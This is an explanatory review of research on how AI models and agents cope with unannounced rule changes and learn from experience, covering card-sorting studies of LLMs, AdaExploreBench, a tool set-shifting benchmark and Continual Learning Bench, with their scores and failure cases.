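In ARC-AGI-3, what an agent learns in the first level of a game is supposed to stay true in later levels. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested people on rules that stop being true, and researchers have now given AI models the same kind of test. Two tests from 2026 silently change the rules on agents that also have to gather their own evidence or choose their own tools.

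### Sorting cards by a rule that changes

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, each card shows one to four copies of a coloured shape. The test-taker matches each new card to one of four others. The rule is to match by colour, shape or number, but the tester says only whether each answer is right. After a run of correct answers, often ten, the tester switches to another rule without warning.

A perseverative error is an answer that follows the old rule after it has changed. A few are unavoidable, because people usually discover the change only by getting an answer wrong. People who keep making them have trouble giving up the old rule.

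Hao, Alexandre and Yu gave a 64-card version to three models and 30 healthy adults (*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, 2025). The models saw the cards as images or read descriptions of them, and either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. The table shows averages for people and for three of the model conditions. Completing a rule means getting ten cards right in a row.

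| Test taker | Rules completed | Perseverative errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text, with reasoning | 5.0 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text, no reasoning | 0.5 | 15.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, images, no reasoning | 0.1 | 1.7 | 40.0 |

With text and reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than people, but it rarely completed even one rule without reasoning. Gemini made the fewest perseverative errors in the table, but only because it almost never learned a rule it could keep using after the change. A count of perseverative errors therefore means little unless the test taker first learned the old rule.

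de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, reached a much less favourable result with six open models. The models had to sort 102 cards without reasoning first, and they got 27% to 44% right, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. Random choice among four cards would get 25%. The models didn't make fewer perseverative errors as they saw more cards under a new rule, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

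The two studies mostly agree once we account for reasoning, since the models that Hao and colleagues tested also failed without it. De Langis and colleagues deliberately left reasoning out because people take the test under time pressure and answer in about a second. That makes sense for comparing models with the human mind, but a test of whether an agent can cope with a changed database should allow reasoning, because the agent would be able to reason in actual use.

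Newer models do better. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh tested 11 people and ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A rule ended after five correct answers in a row, and the score for each rule was five divided by the number of guesses taken. People averaged about 0.8, or a little over six guesses per rule. The best models matched or beat the human range when the cards came as text, but models generally did worse with images.

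On images, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. They drifted away from it or went back to one that the feedback had shown to be wrong. Haznitrama and colleagues also had software restate the model's current guess and the latest feedback on every turn. This seemed to help, although even the clearest gain, on the hardest image version, narrowly missed statistical significance. The models could already see the whole history, so any gain would suggest that they had trouble using information they had.

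### Does a famous test still measure flexibility?

The card test is decades old, and the models' training data probably includes many descriptions of it. To check whether the models were repeating that material, Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a task about alien planetary systems. Types of orbit replaced shapes, atmospheric gases replaced colours, and moons replaced the number of symbols. The three models scored about as well as before, so they weren't relying on familiar cards or wording.

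However, the disguised test kept the original's logic, in which one of three features decided the answer and the rule switched after ten correct answers. A model that had learned this pattern from descriptions of the original could expect a switch in the alien version too. De Langis and colleagues made the timing less predictable by changing the rule after 10 to 15 cards, whether or not the model had learned it. But they also told the models that the rule would change, so the models only had to work out when.

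The original instructions also said that the rule would never combine several features. When Hao and colleagues removed that sentence, the number of rules completed fell from 4.8 to 2.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 4.6 to 3.5 for GPT-4o, but only from 5.0 to 4.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The apparent flexibility of Gemini and GPT-4o depended partly on having a short list of possible rules.

Sorting cards is also easier than most real tasks because the feedback is never wrong. Once a model knows the rule, it can tell from a single "wrong" that the rule has changed. A model that fails the card test even when allowed to reason therefore has a real problem with changing rules. Passing only requires switching between a few known rules with perfect feedback, which is a much narrower skill than noticing an unexpected change in real work.

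### A decision rule with a silent change

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, tests agents without giving them a short list of rules to choose from. In each of 256 scenarios, the agent makes 96 decisions in 12 batches. Each case has eight numerical fields, but only three matter, and the agent isn't told which. For each case, the agent picks one of four actions, ordered from mildest to strongest.

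One scenario concerns a factory supervisor who has to schedule a work order. The supervisor can keep the current sequence of work, change the sequence, authorise overtime or move the order to another line. The rule changes after the seventh batch:

| Field | Effect of a higher value before the change | Effect after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining hours of labour | Stronger action | Stronger action |
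| Trend in the line's output | Milder action | Stronger action |
| Expected machine recovery time | Stronger action | None |
| Forecast machine downtime | None | Stronger action |

Every scenario has the same kind of rule change. It replaces one relevant field with another, reverses the effect of a second, and leaves the direction of the third's effect unchanged. The agent is not told whether or when the rule will change.

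The rule in the factory scenario adds up the evidence from the relevant fields. If $\tilde{x}_j$ is the value of field $j$ rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, $w_j$ its weight and $b$ a constant, the evidence for stronger action is

$$e = b + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{relevant}} w_j\,\tilde{x}_j.$$

Reversing a field changes the sign of its weight. In other scenarios, the evidence depends on the weakest relevant condition, the strongest one, or the first decisive one in an order of priority. The agent gets a description of these four types but doesn't know which one applies.

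Before each batch, the agent can run probes, which are imaginary cases it designs, and see the payoff of all four actions for each one. It keeps a record of its probes, but the software removes completed decisions from its context and leaves only their payoffs. The agent can therefore notice a change from a fall in its payoffs or from an unexpected probe result.

### How the models scored

The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one. For each case, let $p$ be 1 for the best action and 0 for the worst, with the other two in between according to their payoffs. If $\bar{p}$ is the agent's average and $\bar{b}$ the average for random choice, then

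$$\text{CA} = \frac{\bar{p}-\bar{b}}{1-\bar{b}}.$$

In one factory case, the payoffs were 0.14 for keeping the sequence, 0.50 for changing it, −0.31 for overtime and −0.33 for moving the order. If this were the only case, changing the sequence would score 100%, keeping it would score 28%, and moving the order would score −66%.

A second measure, change recognition, compares the agent's description of the rule just before the change with its description at the end. The agent has to identify the field that stopped mattering, the field that started mattering and the field that reversed. The score combines how many of these three it found with how many of its claimed changes were right.

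| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Change recognition | Distinct probes per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 63.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 47.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 44.5% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7% | 25.9% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 10.0% | 23 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 10.3% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.3% | 13.8% | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5 |

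The six models at the top of the table lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they still scored 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level, although they had about as long to learn the second rule as the first. The bottom two models had learned so little before the change that their scores could hardly fall.

Three people rated 40 of the scenarios for plausibility, but nobody took the test, so there is no human score for comparison. Handling eight numerical fields at once is hard, so a person might well score below 67%.

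### Half-noticed changes

The change recognition scores overstate how well the best models noticed the change, because an agent that finds both replaced fields but misses the reversal still gets 80%. Gemini 3.8 Flash found all three parts of the change in only 19.5% of the scenarios, and GPT-6 Sol in 17.6%. Across all eight models, the agents described exactly the same rule before and after the change in 36.3% of the scenarios.

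Models found 33.5% of the replaced fields but only 10.8% of the reversed ones. Scoring explains part of the gap, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it has the direction right both before and after the change. But the best models show the gap too. Gemini found 73.6% of the replacements and only 27.7% of the reversals.

GPT-6 Sol made this mistake in the factory scenario. Before the change, it correctly described all three relevant fields. Straight after the change, it ran two probes that differed only in the output trend, which is the comparison needed to find the reversal. The higher trend raised the payoff of overtime and lowered the payoff of changing the sequence, a milder action, so a rising trend now favoured stronger action. Yet in the next batch, Sol was given a line whose output was falling fast and chose the strongest action, as the old rule suggested, which earned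 the worst possible payoff. At the end of the scenario, it named the new downtime field but still gave the old direction for output.

Sol had moved the trend only from −1 to 1 on a scale from −16 to 16, so the payoffs shifted slightly. A wider comparison would have made the reversal easier to see. Still, the evidence was available to Sol, and it did not revise its earlier conclusion.

### Why more probing didn't reliably help

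Across the eight models, those that probed more tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.92. But this may be because stronger models both probe more and reason better. Among the top three, DeepSeek probed the most and scored the lowest.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Wang and colleagues forced seven of the models to probe before every batch. The average number of distinct probes rose from 43 to 63. Average calibrated accuracy fell by 1.4 points, which chance could easily explain, while GPT-6 Sol's fell by 7.9 points.

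An extra probe helps only if the competing rules predict different payoffs for it. If the agent raises the hours of labour and the output trend together, and a stronger action becomes best, it can't tell whether the trend now favours stronger action or still favours mild action but was outweighed by the labour hours. The easiest way to detect a change is to repeat an old probe. The payoffs contain no randomness, so a different result for the same case proves that the rule has changed. The five models with the highest calibrated accuracy tended to recognise changes better in scenarios where they repeated more probes. But repeating probes wasn't enough on its own. DeepSeek repeated 16 old probes per scenario and Gemini only 10, but Gemini identified the changes better.

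Two other conditions show how much of the difficulty came from the change and how much from gathering evidence. Removing the change raised calibrated accuracy by 6.2 points on average. Keeping the change but leaving the completed decisions in view raised it by 9.4. These averages exclude Qwen3.5 9B; with it, they are 5.3 and 10.3. Wang and colleagues did not run Gemini in these conditions.

The average gain from removing the rule change hides large differences between models. DeepSeek gained 14.7 points and GPT-6 Sol only 0.6. Wang and colleagues take Sol's result as a sign that it adapts well, but Sol also did worse when the rule changed. It ran only 57 probes when the rule stayed fixed, compared with 99 when it changed, so it may have stopped early with a less accurate understanding of the fixed rule.

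The second average could suggest that models notice changes once they have enough evidence. The change recognition scores don't support this. For the seven models, they averaged 22.6% in the ordinary test and 20.7% when past decisions stayed in view. The models also got no better at naming the relevant fields. Perhaps they copied actions that had worked in similar cases without understanding the rule any better. Forced probing had the opposite effect. It raised average change recognition to 26.1% but didn't improve decisions. An agent can therefore choose better actions without describing the change better, and describe it better without choosing better actions. (Whether a correct description means that the agent recognised its own error is a further question.)

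### When the working tools change

The second test is closer to the database agent's broken tool. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) had agents schedule meetings with three groups of five tools. All 15 tools are described as doing the same job, but only one group works at a time. When a call fails, the agent gets a failure message with no reason.

The three groups are A, B and C. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. The run then splits into three continuations: A works again (the reversal), C works for the first time (the novel continuation), or B keeps working (the control). All three start from the same saved session, so the agent has the same history in each, and any difference in average behaviour between the control and the other two must come from the change. After another 25 turns, the reversal and the novel continuation each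 split again in the same way.

For each period $k$ after a change, $s_k$ is the share of the agent's scheduling calls that went to the working group. Set-shifting accuracy multiplies these shares:

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k.$$

An agent that sends half its calls to the working group in each of two periods scores 0.25. Ye separately measured the share of turns on which the agent completed its task, which requires at least one call to the working group. The table gives results at the end of turn 65, from 16 runs per model.

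| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 (98% completed) | 0.27 (100%) | 0.14 (87%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 (94%) | 0.41 (75%) | 0.38 (66%) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 (100%) | 0.31 (99%) | 0.06 (60%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 (80%) | 0.45 (74%) | 0.15 (39%) |

GPT-5.5 has one of the lowest accuracy scores but some of the highest completion rates. It often called tools from several groups on the same turn, so it usually included the working group but also made many calls to the others. An agent that called one tool from every group on every turn would complete every task, but its accuracy would be only 1/9, or 0.11.

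GPT-5.5's low score isn't mainly a failure to adapt, because it scored about the same in the control, where nothing changed, as when A started working again. It did have some trouble with the novel continuation, where completion fell to 87%. Completion fell to 69% when C first worked after a longer sequence of A, B and A again.

Calling every group is a reasonable precaution when extra calls aren't penalized, but in a workplace it would be slower and might exceed limits on how often an agent can use a service. When an agent always calls every group, a high completion rate also doesn't show that it noticed a change, because it can complete the task without knowing which group works.

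DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved very differently. In 12 of 16 runs, it had settled on B before C started working. Whenever it later missed the working group in those runs, it went back to B, the same perseverative error as in the card test. In one of the other runs, it had used only A from the start. After A's tools failed again, its reasoning included "All failed", but it took meeting times from a supporting tool, drafted the message and finished without trying another group. MiMo-V2.5 had never properly settled on one group. In one run, it responded to the failures by more than doubling its calls to A and B, and never tried C.

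These agents could see that their calls had failed. Ye also tried a clearer message saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable, but it hardly changed the accuracy of either GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek. Ye tested this message in only four or five runs per model, but the result suggests that the agents had more trouble deciding to look elsewhere than detecting a failure.

### Ability and default behaviour

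Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had just worked, switch groups as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups on the same turn. The table shows averages over the different continuations. A missed turn is a turn after C started working on which the agent called no tool from the working group.

| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Missed turns without it | Missed turns with it |
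|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |

The rise from 0.14 to 0.86 exaggerates how much better GPT-5.5 became at adapting. The formula penalises every call outside the working group, so the ban on mixing groups raises the score even if the agent adapts no better. The fall in missed turns is better evidence, because an agent that already calls several groups can't reduce its missed turns just by calling fewer groups. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek stopped missing the working group altogether, so the instruction did improve how they responded to failure.

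Both models could therefore switch tools but didn't do so reliably by default. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from failing the card test to near-perfect scores when it reasoned first. A low score on such a test may show how a model behaves under particular instructions, and a developer could sometimes fix the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt.

That fix works only if the developer knows what kind of change to expect. Ye's instruction told the agent which strategy to use. The instruction would not help if a tool still returned results but switched prices from dollars to cents, because no call would fail. An instruction that only warned of possible changes would be a stricter test of whether the agent can work out its own response.

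MiMo-V2.5 received the same instruction and barely improved. It may be unable to follow such a policy over a long session, or it may need different wording, and testing one prompt can't show which. Ye notes that the two most improved models also rank higher on a general capability index, but a pattern across four models is weak evidence.

Tool descriptions can also change how many tools an agent calls by default. In a separate experiment with cloud storage tools, Ye described five groups of tools either as parts of one service or as rival providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when they were described as one service, but only about one when they were described as rivals. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also called fewer groups when they were described as rivals, dropping from 3.5 to 1.2, but it usually picked a group that didn't work.

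### Small samples and simple worlds

Ye's main results come from 16 runs per model, and the tests of the new instruction come from eight. The patterns for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo held in a second harness with four runs each. Claude Opus 4.8 also called several groups when C first worked, and it completed 99% of its tasks, but that result comes from six runs. *AdaExploreBench* has many more scenarios, but they all use the same kind of change, which happens only once.

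Neither test included GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer on ARC-AGI-3, and *AdaExploreBench* included no Claude model. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest systems of October 2026 notice an unannounced rule change.

In both tests, a change is also less ambiguous than it would usually be at work. A tool in Ye's test either always works or always fails during a given period. A repeated probe in *AdaExploreBench* always gives the same payoffs until the rule changes, so agents in either test never have to decide whether a surprising result was bad luck. Ye suggests making the tools fail at random in future versions, which would bring back the trade-off between false alarms and slow detection.

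*AdaExploreBench* doesn't measure whether agents report changes that never happened, because in its version without a change they describe the rule only once, at the end. An agent that kept suspecting a new rule might do well in the changed scenarios but abandon a correct rule in a stable one. Ye's control comes closer, because it shows whether an agent stays with a group that still works. DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly did, and it was also one of the models that had the most trouble leaving a group that had stopped working.

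## Can a system with fixed weights keep improving from experience?

Most of the tests so far followed an agent through a single game or a single run of work. A company that keeps a database agent for months would also want it to work better in the tenth week than in the first. Because developers freeze the weights of deployed models, that improvement has to come from what the model reads, either in its current context or in notes from earlier sessions. In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench, which measures how much such systems gain from experience. The best system achieved about a quarter of the available improvement.

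### How a frozen model adapts

With in-context learning, a line such as "Electronics prices are in cents" can be enough to change the agent's next query, but whether a model makes good use of that line depends on its training. In the 2010s, researchers in meta-reinforcement learning trained networks on many different tasks so that they would learn how to adapt to new ones. Let $W$ be the weights, $h_t$ everything that has happened so far in the current episode, and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. Training looks for the weights that earn the most reward on average across tasks:

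$$\max_W\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad \text{with each action drawn from } \pi_W(\,\cdot \mid h_t).$$

Suppose the practice tasks are a thousand databases, half with prices in cents and half in dollars. Each episode has ten questions about prices, worth one point each, and the network loses 0.2 points each time it checks the unit. A network that always assumes dollars averages 5 points. A network that checks once and remembers the result within the episode gets 9.8. No fixed assumption can do as well, so training favours weights that make the network check. The trained network can then adapt to a database it has never seen, with no further change to its weights.

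How well the learned habit works depends on the practice tasks. If prices never changed format during a practice episode, a second check would never have helped, so the network would not have learned to check again when an engineer changes the column.

AI companies now use the same idea on a much larger scale. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), they are betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will let the models pick up new skills within a session.

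The context window eventually fills, though, and the harness then has to delete or summarise older material. Models can also get worse before it fills. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that performance may degrade if a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. A model may also give recent events too much weight, even when the older ones are still in the window.

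Long histories are expensive too. If each question adds $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model reads the whole history every time, $N$ questions require it to read

$$L\,(1+2+\dots+N) = \frac{L\,N(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 40 questions that is $820L$, compared with $40L$ for an agent that starts fresh each time. For 400 questions it is $80{,}200L$. Providers can reuse earlier computation, which lowers the price, but the history still grows.

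### How notes go wrong

An agent with an external memory doesn't have to reread its whole history. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early example. After each attempt at a task, such as boiling water in a simulated world, a separate module wrote sentences about what causes what, including which actions had not helped. On the next attempt, the agent picked the sentences that seemed relevant.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* divides the lifecycle of such a memory into four stages: writing, compression, retrieval, and revision or forgetting. Agents can fail at any of them.

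*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) isolates a failure in how models compress experience into lessons. It compares lessons that a model draws from a whole batch of experiences with lessons that it keeps updating as experiences arrive. The continuously updated lessons led to scores 17 to 38 points lower. The model normally had every stored lesson in its context during the test, so failed retrieval doesn't explain the loss. Repeated rewriting may remove necessary details. For example, "Electronics prices are in cents" could become "prices are in cents", and an agent that has thrown away the original queries can't restore the missing word.

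Retrieval can spread an error already in the notes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* reports that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. If the database agent has saved a query that mistakenly counts deleted customers, it is likely to reuse the query, get another wrong count and perhaps save that as well. Correct records can also mislead an agent if they don't fit the new task.

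How widely an agent applies a lesson matters as much as whether the lesson is right. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this in a 12-round series of code repairs, keeping the proposed skills and the decisions about which to keep the same. How widely the agent retrieved a skill determined whether the skill improved or harmed overall performance.

An agent may also fail to check its memory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a case in which Claude risked disrupting a meeting even though its memory, which it had not checked, contained a solution.

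### Which tasks can reveal learning?

Asking ordinary test questions in a row doesn't test learning. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on the benchmark, Asawa (2026) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition, where solving the third problem needn't help with the fourth.

Asawa and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a task. A system must start well below the maximum score because it can't already know the answers from training (headroom). The task's problems must share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a database. Earlier problems must provide evidence about that structure through error messages, scores or other observations. Two or three experts in each field also judged whether the task was realistic and whether a system could learn from it.

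| Task | Length | What a system can learn | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates that groups of products share | Accurate forecasts |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names and data formats | Correct answers with few queries |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | A correct map of the channels |
| Code repair | 19 bugs | How two codebases are organised | Fixes in few steps |
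| Cohort studies | 20 reports | What affects survival in a fictional disease | Better estimates than one average for everyone |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | Profit |

The tasks differ in how much they test an agent's response to a changed rule. In the radio, sales and cohort tasks, the underlying truth stays the same and only the agent's view of it changes. In code repair, the agent moves to a second codebase, but what it learned about the first is still true. Only in the database and poker tasks can a good lesson later become a bad one. In poker, earlier opponents also return, so an agent that deletes its notes on them has to learn about them again.

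### Forty questions and a migration

The database holds Amazon product data in ten tables. Asawa and colleagues shortened the column names, so that "price" became "prc", and made the categories inconsistent. Electronics prices are in cents and the others in dollars, for example, and one category has no table of product attributes. An expert wrote 40 questions. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries on each before it answers, and a correct answer after $q$ queries earns

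$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}.$$

A correct answer scores 0.87 after two queries and 0.47 after eight, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers the layout can therefore score higher than an equally capable one that has to rediscover it.

After question 20, a migration changes the database. It renames the attributes table for musical instruments, removes some of its rows and adds a replacement. It splits the review dates for that category into separate year and month columns and blanks 30% of the old values. It also adds a column of updated Electronics prices but keeps the old column.

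The leftover columns are the hardest part to notice. A query on the old price column still runs and returns plausible prices that may all be out of date. A count of reviews by the old date column also runs, but the result is too low. The agent has to trace a wrong answer to a fact that was right a few questions earlier.

### Gain and headroom

To measure learning, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it starts fresh every time. The gain on problem $t$ is

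$$g_t = r_t^{\text{keep}} - r_t^{\text{fresh}}.$$

A hard problem lowers both terms, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the headroom, which is the distance from the system's fresh-start average to the highest possible average reward:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{keep}} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}.$$

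Suppose the maximum score is 1. A system that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. A stronger system that goes from 0.70 to 0.73 gains 0.03 out of a possible 0.30, or 10%. The first system learned more from experience, but the second would still give the manager better answers.

Dividing by headroom also magnifies small changes when the reward is already near its maximum. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 counts as a 30% gain, more than the first system's much larger improvement. A fall from 0.90 to 0.87 counts as −30%, while the same fall from 0.40 counts as only −5%. Gain is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying rewards.

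Normalised reward uses the same formula but replaces each system's own fresh-start score with that of GPT-5.4, so a system that does worse than a fresh GPT-5.4 gets a negative score.

### What the twelve systems scored

The launch results cover five models and six ways of keeping experience. "Full history" leaves every earlier exchange in the context. With a notepad, the model has to keep its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a playbook and updates it after every problem. The other two, Claude Code and Codex, are coding agents that summarise long conversations.

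| Model | Method | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost per task run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27 |
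| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 19.5% | 10.2% | $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4% | 8.0% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15 |

(The paper labels the cost column as an average across tasks, but the costs of the six tasks add up to these amounts, so they appear to be for the whole benchmark.)

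In Asawa and colleagues' table, dedicated memory systems didn't reliably improve learning over simply keeping the full history, and they could cost much more. Full history clearly beat ACE, the most expensive system, but with GPT-5.4 it had the same gain as Mem0, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad came out slightly ahead. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems.

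The averages also conceal large differences between tasks. Dividing the published gain on each task by its headroom gives the following normalised gains.

| Task | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 65% | 75% | 57% | 42% |
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 11% | 24% | 36% |
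| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 23% | 38% | 20% |
| Code repair | 23% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 27% |
| Cohort studies | 7% | −13% | 16% | −2% | −3% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | −4% | −2% |

The headline figure of 25.4% combines a 71% gain on sales with a 3% gain on poker, so it is weak evidence of how well the same system would learn a new job.

On the database task, both Claude Code and Mem0 did better than full history with the same model. A database layout is a short list of separate facts, which may be easier to use as notes than in a long transcript. On radio monitoring, full history did better for GPT-5.4. By the last stage the agent has to keep track of 13 channels, and a system that retrieves ten memories at a time may miss some of them. These explanations are guesses, but the results suggest that no single way of storing experience suits every task.

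The best database result, from Claude Code, averaged 0.55 per question, compared with 0.21 when it started fresh, which still leaves plenty of room for improvement. These averages cover all 40 questions, so they combine learning the original layout with relearning it after the migration. An agent that learned quickly at first could score well overall even if it adapted badly later.

In poker, Sonnet 4.6 did worse when it could draw on experience. It won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of poker stakes) when it treated every hand as its first, but only 115 with its notepad. In the cohort task, the same notepad system had the largest normalised gain in the table but still did worse than reporting one average for every group. Its gain was large because it started from an even worse score.

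Small differences in these tables mean little. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times with its experience kept but only once from a fresh start, and their error margins for gain leave out the uncertainty in that single run. Some figures have also changed since the paper. Their leaderboard now lists a gain of 24.1% for the best system and 15.6% for GPT-5.4 with a notepad, which is twice the figure in the paper.

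Memory systems did better on another benchmark, *SCLATE* (2026), which ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays. Every setup with memory beat the same harness without it. The two results are compatible, because *SCLATE* compared memory with having none, while Asawa and colleagues also compared it with keeping everything. Adding a specialised memory system to a harness that already kept notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

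### An overcorrected forecast and a dismissed note

Two recorded failures show how a system can go wrong even when it has the relevant experience. In the sales task, the agent forecasts 75 combinations of product, store and year, and gets a single score for all of them. After scoring 0.945, an agent concluded that its sales forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York was too high. It changed the forecast to about 228 a year with no growth. Its next score was 0.936, and it concluded that the new forecast was too low. It then forecast sales of 321 in 2036, growing about 16% a year to 580 in 2040.

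In his talk, Asawa explains that the agent should have combined the lessons from the two rounds and moved to a forecast in between. Instead, it let the newer lesson replace the older one and returned to the kind of forecast it had just rejected. The score didn't show which products were wrong or in which direction, and a fall of 0.009 across 75 forecasts is very weak evidence about one bed frame, so the agent was learning from noise.

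The cohort task requires the opposite skill, carrying evidence forward. An agent reads studies of a fictional disease, none of which measures everything, and estimates survival for 36 groups of patients after each study. At the fifteenth study, 28 of the groups depended on variables that the new data didn't include. The agent had relevant information from earlier studies in its notepad, but it dismissed these groups as "cohort definitions from a different study schema that don't apply here". It gave all 28 the same three survival estimates and scored 0.005, about what a flat average would score.

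A larger memory would not have helped either agent. The first overreacted to recent feedback, and the second wrongly decided that its old evidence was irrelevant.

Asawa and colleagues call the sales case a failure of stability and the cohort case a failure of plasticity. The second label is debatable, since the agent failed to reuse something it already had. They also split each system's gain into the same two parts. A variant is a stretch of problems under the same conditions, such as one poker opponent. Gain on the first problem of each variant counts as stability, and gain on the rest counts as plasticity:

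$$\hat g = \hat g_{\text{stability}} + \hat g_{\text{plasticity}}.$$

By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, while the gains from full history and Claude Code came more from plasticity. GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no stability, so its gains came almost entirely after it had seen at least one problem from the new variant.

The split between stability and plasticity is rough. If each half of the database task counts as a variant, only questions 1 and 21 contribute to stability, and at question 1 the agent has nothing to remember. If an agent learns at question 5 that Electronics prices are in cents and uses that at question 30, the benefit counts as plasticity, even though the agent is using an old fact.

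### When earlier work is meant to help

A system may also show no gain because the earlier tasks contained nothing it could use. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with controlled sequences, in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones. A naive sequence doesn't guarantee that anything will be reusable. In a controlled sequence, the database agent might first find each customer's total spending, then find each customer's refunds, and then subtract the refunds from the spending.

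In a comparison of memory designs on coding, research and language tasks, the naive sequences did little to distinguish the designs, while the controlled ones showed more clearly which had greater plasticity. So a disappointing result on a naive sequence doesn't prove that a memory system is bad, and similar scores don't prove that two systems are equally good.

The advantage didn't carry over reliably to naive sequences or to held-out tasks, which test whether the lessons generalise. In both, memory often brought only small gains and sometimes made agents worse. A system can be good at using a lesson where someone has arranged for it to apply but bad at recognising where it doesn't. Tasks at work aren't arranged in this way, so a score on a controlled sequence probably overestimates how much memory will help.

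*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) is more encouraging about one kind of generalisation. Its agents learn from basic tasks and then attempt advanced ones that combine three to six elementary actions. The benefit of that experience stayed fairly stable as the combinations got longer, even on tasks that agents without it could barely solve. But these advanced tasks, like those in the controlled sequences, recombine what the agent has already practised.

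A single gain figure also doesn't show how past experience helped. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies agents that run a series of machine-learning experiments, and separately measures how past experience affects their starting point, exploration and final result. An agent that starts with a better guess but then explores less could reach a final result that is no better.

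### Scores for newer models

On 25 November 2026, the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard still listed only the twelve launch systems. The capability evaluations in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't include the benchmark. The 25.4% figure is therefore for a model from February 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

There is some evidence that they would. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a test on Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game. Access to files that persisted between sessions improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Comparing gains is the right approach, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give their size, so Fable 5's gain could still be small.

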